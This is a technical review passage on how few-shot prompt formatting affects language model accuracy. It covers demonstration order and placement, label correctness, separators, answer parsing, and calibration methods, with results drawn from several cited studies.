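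Sampling error probably makes the two figures look more alike than they are, because it adds to both. Suppose a new order changes whether the model is right on one question in ten, at random in either direction. With the 500 test questions used here, that alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point.

GPT-5 nano was one of two models for which the order of the demonstrations mattered more than their selection. Its order effect was 2.3 points and its selection effect was 2.0. Li and colleagues describe it as the most order-sensitive model they tested, but this is true only relative to its selection effect, since three of the smaller models had larger order effects.

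A good order is easy to find with labelled data to test on. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on a development set and kept the best one. On classification tasks, it reached 99% of the accuracy of the order that did best on the test questions. An average order already comes close, though. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 128 orders should be only about 5 points above the average, so if the average is 70%, an average order reaches 93% of the best accuracy. The chosen orders also didn't transfer between datasets, as the best one for GSM8K did no better than average on MATH, another set of maths problems, and vice versa.

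Researchers are still working on how to find good orders. *PLR* (2026) applies the Plackett–Luce model, a statistical model of rankings, to the problem. *Order Matters* (2024) cites earlier work by Kumar and Talukdar, who searched for good orders while also learning the separator tokens between demonstrations. The effect of order tends to fade with many demonstrations, although *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that it persists when the demonstrations include worked reasoning.

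### Random labels and missing labels

Reordering leaves each demonstration intact, whereas Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which parts of a demonstration help. They used six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. They scored each model in two ways and counted each combination as a separate model, for twelve in total. The direct method measures the probability of each label given the query, and the channel method measures the probability of the query text given each label.

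| Contents of the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| Real inputs, random labels from the correct set | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Unrelated sentences, random labels from the correct set | usually a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Real inputs, random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points below random labels (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Inputs only | close to or worse than no demonstrations |
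| Labels only | close to or worse than no demonstrations |

Random labels lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the gain over having no demonstrations in three of the four setups tested. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10 points.

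The most informative comparison for format is between real inputs with random words as labels and real inputs with no labels. The random words add no information about the task, but with the channel method these demonstrations kept 75% to 87% of the gain, while inputs without labels did significantly worse. Min and colleagues suggest that the pairs lead the model to copy the pattern. If three reviews are each followed by a word, the model is likely to continue the fourth with a word, whereas after three reviews without labels it is likely to produce another review. Min and colleagues use "format" to mean only this pairing of inputs with labels. They did not test separators on their own, though random labels also did little harm with a second, hand-written set of templates.

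Random labels caused only a small loss partly because, with the direct method, several of the models were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels. Wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much further. Some drops were also much larger than the average, such as one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial phrases. Min and colleagues cite a reply by Kim and colleagues, who found that swapping labels for their opposites lowers accuracy substantially. *Mind the instructions* (2023) describes further work in which correct pairing matters, to an extent that depends on the model's size and how detailed the instruction is.

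Correct labels must matter when the model has no other way to learn what the labels mean. In Gao and Gao's test with "foo" and "bar", random labels would have left the model nothing to learn. With "positive" and "negative", a model has already learned in pretraining which word suits which review, so the demonstrations mainly need to show what kind of answer to give. Worked solutions fall in between. According to Min and colleagues, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that reasoning borrowed from a different example lowers performance a lot, while errors in the equations lower it much less.

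### Before or after the query

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five demonstrations around a chat prompt without changing their order. They placed the block at the start or end of the system message, which holds general instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message that follows. Only the last position puts the demonstrations after the query. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

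On MMLU, average accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.5% with the demonstrations in any of the three positions before the query, and the differences were not statistically significant. With the demonstrations after the query, it fell to 45.2%. Cobbina and Zhou report that demonstrations at the start of the prompt gave the most accurate and stable answers overall, but the MMLU scores support only putting them somewhere before the query. No position was best for every model. The smallest Qwen model usually did best with the demonstrations in the system message, and Llama-3-70B with them at the start of the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou therefore advise users to test the placement.

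Without demonstrations, the models averaged 33.6% on MMLU, which is very low for a group that includes models with 70 billion parameters. The demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing the models how to write an answer that the scoring program could read.

Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes without testing them. Early tokens can influence everything after them, and the conversations used to train chat models may usually have demonstrations in the same place. A simpler possibility is that when the demonstrations come last, the prompt ends with the last demonstration's label instead of where the query's label should go, so the natural continuation is a new demonstration.

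### Ten models from 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial models are also affected. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten of them rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with 25 demonstrations in each prompt. They ran each prompt with the demonstrations in four orders and counted the ratings that changed in at least one order. They then moved all or half of the demonstrations after the query. The table shows five of the ten models.

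| Model | Ratings changed by order | Ratings changed by position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 39.4% |

A changed rating is not necessarily worse, and a borderline review can easily move from 3 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the clearest loss, with accuracy falling by 26 points when all the demonstrations came after the query. These prompts also end with a demonstration's label instead of the slot for the query's label.

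Some ratings might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues assume there is no randomness at temperature zero and did not repeat prompts at that setting. At temperature 0.7, two runs of the same prompt disagreed on 13.5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings, more than the 12% that changed with order at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings did not change between repeated runs, so the 18% of its ratings that changed with order are much better evidence of an order effect.

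Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt one element at a time, but only with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The baseline put "Sentence: " before each input and "Label: " before each label, on separate lines. Averaged over five datasets, its accuracy was 55.6%, and 26.1% of the answers changed between a random order of the demonstrations and one that ran from the highest class to the lowest. The table gives the change in both figures in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets, taken over datasets and sets of demonstrations.

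| Change to the prompt | Accuracy | Answers changed by order |
|---|---|---|
| Space instead of colon and space after field names | −5.5 (6.9) | +11.2 (12.8) |
| Tab instead of colon and space after field names | −4.4 (8.8) | +15.6 (17.5) |
| Input and label on one line, joined by a space | −7.9 (8.5) | +15.6 (9.6) |
| Tab before the label's field name | −3.2 (2.8) | +3.1 (2.3) |
| Instruction phrased as a question | −3.6 (4.5) | +20.5 (16.1) |
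| Instruction phrased as a statement | +2.0 (1.6) | −3.4 (4.1) |
| Instruction without the list of labels | −3.7 (17.5) | +8.4 (22.6) |
| Instruction that says the labels are ordered | +2.8 (3.4) | +8.5 (11.6) |

All four whitespace changes lowered average accuracy, though most of the standard deviations are larger than the effects. These changes alter the label separator and the field names but never the example separator. In the last column, a worse template tends to make the model more sensitive to order, which suggests that template and layout interact. One possible reason is that weaker separators make the demonstrations harder to tell apart. That can't fully explain the pattern, because the largest increase in sensitivity came from turning the instruction into a question, which leaves every separator unchanged.

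Qwen3-8B was 7.1 points more accurate on these tasks when given no demonstrations. The table therefore shows how format affects a model that would have done better without them.

### Why the order reaches the answer

If demonstrations are independent examples of one task, shuffling them doesn't change the evidence they provide. It does change the input to a transformer, and two parts of the transformer's design depend on order.

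One is causal attention. At each layer, attention updates a token's vector $h_i$ with a weighted average over the tokens it can see:

$$h_i' = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}$$

The score $z_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ uses information from token $j$, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. The condition $j \le i$, called the causal mask, lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If demonstration 1 comes before demonstration 2, the vectors for demonstration 2 include information from demonstration 1, but not the reverse. Swapping the demonstrations therefore changes which one's vectors include information from the other.

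The other is position encoding, which adds information about each token's position, or about the distance between two tokens, to the calculation of $z_{ij}$. A new order changes how far each demonstration is from the query. Without position encoding, the end of the query would draw on the same set of vectors in the first layer whatever the order. From the second layer on, the causal mask would make those vectors depend on the order. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the mask alone lets a network reconstruct the order of its input.

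Even with both features, a model could learn to ignore the order of demonstrations, but order carries meaning in most text, so pretraining does little to encourage this. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learn linear functions from numerical examples. The transformers that gave every example the same position encoding, so that order did not affect their output, did best when the test data differed from the training data.

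### Models that ignore order

Another option is to make the answer independent of the demonstrations' order. The simplest way is to run the prompt in every order and take a vote, but $k$ demonstrations have $k!$ orders, which is 40,320 for eight.

Egressy and Stühmer instead changed the network, and tested the change on the order of answer options in multiple-choice questions. Removing both the position encoding and the causal mask from the prompt makes order irrelevant, but the model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". So they restored the order within each option by numbering every option's tokens from the same starting position, and added a new mask that stops tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another.

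On ARC-challenge, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma-2B scored 55.2% on average over all orders of the options, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. The modified model scored 57.8% on both measures, since its answers can't change with the order. Removing the position encoding and mask without replacing them gave an accuracy of only 32.1%.

The modified models need extra training to adapt to the new design. Egressy and Stühmer also ran them in 32-bit precision because, with coarser rounding, the order of additions inside the network can still affect the result. This precision requires more computation. They did not test the design on demonstrations.

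With demonstrations, such a mask would have another drawback, because no demonstration could help the model interpret another. Fang et al. (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, note that many order-blind methods do worse than ordinary in-context learning and attribute this partly to the loss of such connections. The paper's 2025 version describes a method that represents each demonstration using all the others, whatever their order, and reports better results than ordinary in-context learning on most tasks. *Batch-ICL* (2024) processes the demonstrations separately and combines their effects. It beats the average over all orders, but a well-chosen order might do better still.

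Another reason to ignore order is to reduce computation. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) aims for a model whose computation grows linearly with the number of demonstrations and that doesn't require searching for a good order. *DeepOSets* (2024), which learns numerical functions, processes the examples in parallel instead of as a left-to-right sequence.

These designs require input that marks where each item begins and ends. Egressy and Stühmer give their model a question and a set of options that are already separated, because the software needs the boundaries to number the tokens and build the mask. An ordinary model has to find these boundaries itself.

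## How much of the measured effect comes from the way answers are read?

In some studies, most of the measured effect comes from how the answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge with 12 prompt templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

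This objection weakens some results more than others. Searching a written reply for an answer produces different errors from comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, and the few-shot studies differ in how much each kind of error could affect them.

### When the parser misses the answer

A parser, the program that searches a model's reply for an answer, fails when the right answer comes in a form its author did not expect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found many such failures. On one benchmark, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole output had to match the expected answer and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

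Sometimes the answer never reaches the parser. The same benchmark stops a model's output at the first newline, and Qwen3.6 writes a newline in its reasoning before it gets to an answer. Removing this rule, allowing enough output for the reasoning, and stripping the reasoning before scoring raised the model's accuracy by 85.9 points. Few-shot tests can cut off answers in a similar way when they stop output at the separator used between examples. Another benchmark limited replies to five tokens, which is below the minimum limit the GPT-5.4 interface accepts, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because the parser found letters in the error messages that matched the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

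Unreadable answers can also inflate a score. One task in the audit leaves them out of the total, and Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so the official score was 100%. Counting all the questions makes it 0.2%.

These are extreme cases. Eight of the ten models got different scores from different parsers, but the median difference was only 1.3 points. Still, parsing can affect strong models' scores too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest, better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and lowered no model's score.

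### When the probabilities mislead

Comparing probabilities needs no parser, but it usually covers only one position in the reply and one spelling of each answer. A chat model may begin its reply with something other than the answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked four chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They compared the most probable option letter at the start of the reply with the answer the model wrote. The two disagreed on 10% of the questions for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-7B, which usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". Gemma-7B scored 30.2% when graded on the most probable letter and 50.8% when graded on its written answer. Using the probabilities at a later token, where the letter normally appeared, made the results only slightly steadier.

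The other problem is that a model can split its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". In the film-review task, suppose that after a favourable review the model gives 0.30 to "negative", 0.25 to "positive" and 0.15 to "good" (the numbers are invented). Comparing only the two labels yields "negative", although "positive" and "good" total 0.40. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing each option's probability with how likely the option is in that kind of task regardless of the particular input, much as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3.

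This competition can't always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two most probable options for a prompt $x$, the prediction is safe whenever

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) \;<\; P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x)$$

The left side is all the probability that falls outside the options, and the right side is the gap between the two options. In the example these are 0.45 and 0.05, so counting other words as answers could change which option wins. If "negative" had 0.80 and "positive" 0.10, they would be 0.10 and 0.70, and "negative" would still win even if all the stray probability went to "positive".

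Demonstrations should reduce both problems, because they show the model which labels to use and where to put them. But no method of reading answers is best for every model. On the benchmark with the newline rule, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% from probabilities and 45.7% from written answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from written answers, even without the newline rule.

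### Letting a model judge the answers

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, so the templates differ in wording as well as format. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and labeled the reply as matching the reference answer or not.

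They also checked whether the models kept the same ranking across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the ranking never changed.

| Benchmark | Probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

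The middle columns are the fair comparison. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models beat all four open ones, and adding clearly stronger models makes a ranking look steadier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four open models changed a lot with the template, even when a judge read the answers.

Part of the improvement comes simply from reading the written answer. Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction doesn't begin its answer with the option's label. That may be why Gemma-2 fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A decent parser might have fixed much of this without a judge. On MATH, where the parser uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

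The judge seems reliable. Three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also gave nearly the same results. The improvement extends to an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

The study offers little evidence about few-shot prompts, though. MATH is the only benchmark it describes as few-shot, and the ordinary parser already gave steady results there. The experiment therefore shows that bad scoring can create a large spread, but not that it did so in the separator studies.

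### Answers in the wrong wrapper

Unreadable answers also explain most of the 76-point spread that Mehta found for Phi-4. Mehta asked for answers in five ways, using wrappers, which are fixed text that surrounds a question and sets the form of the answer. The five forms were a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between begin and end markers, and some reasoning followed by an answer. With 200 questions per task and five runs of each, the experiment produced 140,000 replies.

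Mehta recorded whether each reply was right and whether the parser could read it. Parseability is the share of replies the parser could read. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
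| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON wrapper, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the marks that open a Markdown code block, although the prompt forbade Markdown. The parser could read only 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%.

Mehta then fitted a regression that allows for differences between models, tasks and wrappers. An extra 10 points of parseability went with about 8 points of accuracy. This sounds like a discovery about the models, but much of it follows from the scoring rule. Because an unreadable answer counts as wrong,

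$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parseability} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}$$

If the models get about 80% of their readable answers right, the regression has to give roughly this result. The result supports the view that the wrappers mainly changed whether the parser could read an answer, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the models' reasoning.

Mehta's test also made some replies unreadable by limiting them to 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for an answer when the wrapper asks for reasoning first. In practice, though, an unreadable answer can be a real failure, such as when a company's software expects JSON and gets a code block with the right answer inside.

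The finding applies only partly to separators. A wrapper requires the model to write its answer in a different form, but a new separator between demonstrations does not. Few-shot prompts also show the model several answers in the required form. When a study compares the probabilities of fixed labels, as Sclar and colleagues mostly did, parsing errors cannot affect the result because no answers are parsed.

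### The space before the answer letter

In probability scoring, a space at the end of the prompt is invisible on the page but changes which token the evaluator should look up. Most tokenizers join a space to the word after it, so they encode the end of "Answer: D" as `:` and `␣D`. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the evaluator should look up the probability of `␣D`. If it ends with "Answer: ", the space becomes a separate token and the evaluator has to look up `D` instead. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, these are unrelated entries, numbers 423 and 35.

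*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two methods on 15 open models. It measures accuracy and also calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, it sorts the $N$ answers into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

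Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated model, with an error of 0, is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU without demonstrations.

| Model | Accuracy, `D` | Accuracy, `␣D` | ECE, `D` | ECE, `␣D` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
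| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Joining the space to the letter raised accuracy for all 15 models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and improved calibration for 12 of them. Qwen 2.5 72B also replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the top model. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 11.7 points, also for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, but its full results show it on TruthfulQA.

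The effect remained with five demonstrations, even though they used the same tokens as the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% with the separate space and 65.8% with the joined one. When the model reasoned step by step first, the difference shrank to half a percentage point and was no longer statistically significant.

Evaluation libraries disagree on whether to look up `D` or `␣D` because there is a sensible argument for each. The list of options in the prompt usually has "D" at the start of a line, without a space, so `D` matches the token the model has already seen. `␣D` matches how the tokenizer would encode the finished text, and so what the model mostly saw in pretraining. The results favour `␣D`. Adding a space before each letter in the list, so that it also contained `␣D`, did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose score with `␣D` went from 63.9% to 63.3%. With numbered options the two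 methods give identical scores, because this tokenizer never joins a space to a digit.

There is no common rule for whether to tokenize the space before the answer letter together with the letter. According to *Mind the Gap*, the original MMLU paper tokenizes them together, several later papers separate them, and Hugging Face's Lighteval library does one or the other depending on the dataset.

Su and colleagues removed this space. In their prompts, a demonstration ends with "Answer:B", followed directly by the example separator and the next question. Some tokenizers can join a punctuation mark to the letters after it, so a new separator may also change the first token of the next question. Their experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the separator itself.

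### What remains after better scoring

Changing the scoring method removed much of the effect that Sclar and colleagues measured, but not all of it. When they required the model's text to begin with the exact answer, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. When they compared the probabilities of the valid answers, it was 7.5 points. Much of the difference probably comes from replies that contained no valid answer, since with text scoring the correlation between a format's accuracy and its share of valid answers was between 0.64 and 0.96. The remaining 7.5 points can't come from a parser. They could still come from misleading probabilities, but that is less likely here than in the tests of Hua and colleagues, because the demonstrations showed the model exactly where the label goes.

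Written answers also change with the prompt. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer is always the same. Reading the text instead of the first token lowered the entropy from 0.87 to 0.56 for Gemma-7B and from 1.04 to 0.68 for Llama-2-7B. For Mistral-7B, whose first tokens nearly always agreed with its text, the entropy was 0.52 with both methods. So for the models with the most misreadings, reading the text removed about a third of the inconsistency.

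The students' marks in the study by Hua and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. On 73% of the questions, a model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. As in the test by He and colleagues, a steady average can hide many such changes, which matter to someone who asks only one question.

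Rescoring matters most for the separator results of Su and colleagues, but nobody appears to have done it. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of the option letters at the start of a chat model's reply, the method that misread Gemma-7B so often. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 34% and 52% on MMLU, depending on the separator. In *Mind the Gap*, the same model scored 67% to 69% without demonstrations, when its reply already began with "Answer:". The prompts differ in other ways, but a gap of at least 15 points suggests that the separator test missed many answers the model could have given. Some separators may just have made the model less likely to start its reply with a letter.

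GPT-4o's 46-point spread is uncertain for a different reason, which is that Su and colleagues don't report how many of its written replies their parser failed to read. The parser takes the first answer letter it finds, so if a question mark between the demonstrations led GPT-4o to start by answering or correcting them, it would have scored an answer to the wrong question.

The Banking77 result with meaningless labels is harder to attribute to scoring. If a model fails to separate one demonstration from the next, it may pick the wrong class, and changing how the answer is scored would not make it correct.

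## How do separators and templates shift the output distribution?

Separators and templates make some labels more probable regardless of the query. Researchers can measure this bias by checking what the model predicts when the query is empty, and correcting for the bias narrows the accuracy gap between formats. Templates also change how concentrated the probabilities are, which matters most for open-ended writing.

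### Labels the model prefers before it reads the query

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found three biases in GPT-3. The model favours labels that are frequent among the demonstrations (majority label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words that are common in its pretraining text (common token bias). Recency bias can outweigh majority label bias. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. This helps explain why reordering the demonstrations can change accuracy so much.

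GPT-3 showed common token bias when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, predicting "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a category's name is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

Word frequency explains less in a study of newer models. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, three of them diffusion models. The models often gave almost every query the same label. In 14 of these cases, one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the model favored the more common word in only seven. The model's preference without demonstrations predicted the bias better, matching its direction in 33 of 45 cases.

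Zhao and colleagues measured a prompt's combined bias by putting a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the query. For one prompt with two demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although there was no review to judge. That probability changes with the demonstrations, their order and the template.

### Dividing out the bias

Zhao and colleagues then divided each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, a method they call contextual calibration:

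$$q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $C$ is the rest of the prompt, and the prediction is the label with the highest $q$. (This is a different meaning of "calibration" from the match between confidence and accuracy.)

Suppose that with "N/A" in place of the last film review, the model gives 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative". For a real review it gives 0.6 and 0.4, so its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Division gives

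$$q(\text{positive}) = \frac{0.6}{0.7} = 0.857, \qquad q(\text{negative}) = \frac{0.4}{0.3} = 1.333$$

and the answer flips to "negative". The review made "positive" less probable than it was with no review at all, so it counts as evidence for "negative".

With two labels, this amounts to moving the cut-off for answering "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. It also amounts to subtracting a constant from the log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

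$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.41 - 0.85 = -0.44$$

The correction of 0.85 is the same for every query. Brown and colleagues' similar correction for GPT-3 used only the cue "Answer: ", so it does not account for any bias from the demonstrations.

With four demonstrations, contextual calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 improved little on SST-2 (93.6% to 94.3%), but its accuracy on AGNews, a news topic classification dataset, rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Zhao and colleagues also tried 15 formats on SST-2, including question-and-answer, conversation and web-page styles. Calibration raised both the average and the worst accuracy across formats and reduced the differences between them, so part of the variation came from a simple bias that calibration can correct. Some differences remained, and Zhao and colleagues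 say that users still need to look for a good prompt.

### When calibration fails

Contextual calibration assumes that the content-free input is neutral, that the prompt shifts every query's log-odds by the same amount, and that the labels should be equally likely when the input contains no evidence about the label.

No input is perfectly neutral. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which gave 79.0%. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating with "N/A" pushed the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. Calibration divides each label's score by its score on the content-free input, which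 favours labels that scored low on that input, so GPT-J must have scored "N/A" as slightly negative.

The problem is worse when the query has two parts. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both are "N/A", they are identical, which may bias the model toward treating them as a match. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

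The subject matter of a task can also cause bias. When Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random English words in a hate-speech task, it rated "neutral" and "hate" about equally likely. With random words from the dataset, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes are nearly balanced. Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore estimates the bias from 20 strings of random words from the dataset.

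Zhou and colleagues did away with artificial inputs altogether. Their batch calibration averages each label's score over a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled queries and subtracts the average:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \Bigl[\, s(y \mid x_i, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y \mid x_j, C) \Bigr]$$

where $s$ is the log-probability of the label. About ten queries are enough for a good estimate. The table gives accuracy with one demonstration per class.

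| Method | Source of the bias estimate | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | none | 81.2 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | content-free input | 56.9 | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | random words from the dataset | 65.6 | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch | real queries | 82.5 | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration can also introduce errors when one answer is more common than the others. If 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, the average score should lean towards "positive", and subtracting it will cause some positive reviews to be labelled negative. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by averaging over about 100 questions with equal numbers of each answer, but someone has to label those questions first.

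Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, and found less bias in the larger and the instruction-tuned ones. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, their correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, but that of the instruction-tuned version only from 86.6% to 88.7%. On the four-option questions of MMLU, where the base model had little bias to begin with, contextual calibration lowered its accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, depending on the subject area, while the other two methods changed it by less than a point.

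They also applied the correction computed for one style of prompt to another. Only 65 of 624 transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit, and the average effect on accuracy was zero. The three styles were a bare question, a question with an instruction, and a question with an instruction and two examples. These differ far more than two separators do, so a correction might transfer better between small variations of one template.

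If subtracting one number per label restores the accuracy, the model was already distinguishing the queries and the bias was hiding it. Guo and Yuan applied this reasoning to their 45 cases in which a model gave nearly every query the same label. Batch calibration evened out the labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36, while contextual calibration repaired only 16 of the 45. In the nine cases where batch calibration did not restore accuracy, the scores contained no usable information about the query once the bias was gone.

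All these methods compare a fixed set of labels, so they cannot be used for free-form text, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. Labels of several tokens need an adjustment for length, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to contextual calibration. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that calibration takes more computation when a system picks new demonstrations for each query, because the bias must be re-estimated each time.

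### Random strings as separators

If a separator matters partly because of the bias it adds, a meaningless string might work as well as a sensible one. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the label separator "Answer:" with random tokens. They tested eight models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, on nine classification tasks with one demonstration. For each task they drew 160 random strings, measured each one's accuracy on 64 labelled examples, and evaluated the best on the test set. They compared this with 160 attempts by OPRO, in which a language model proposes new separators after seeing how earlier ones scored.

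| Label separator | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 50.3 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| One random string, no selection | 45.1 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| Best of 160 random strings | 61.5 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Best of 160 from OPRO | 63.9 | 76.8 | 75.6 |

The random search came within a few points of OPRO. The gain over "Answer:" is less surprising, since it compares the best of 160 attempts with a single attempt. For GPT-3.5, the gain was only a few percent.

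Averaged over all nine tasks in the paper, an unselected random separator did worse than "Answer:" for each of the seven models in the main comparison. The paper's better-known claim, that a random separator has a better than 40% chance of beating a human-written one, comes from four models on a single dataset, AGNews, where "Answer:" happens to work badly for some of them. A sensible cue is therefore the better choice for someone who can't test alternatives.

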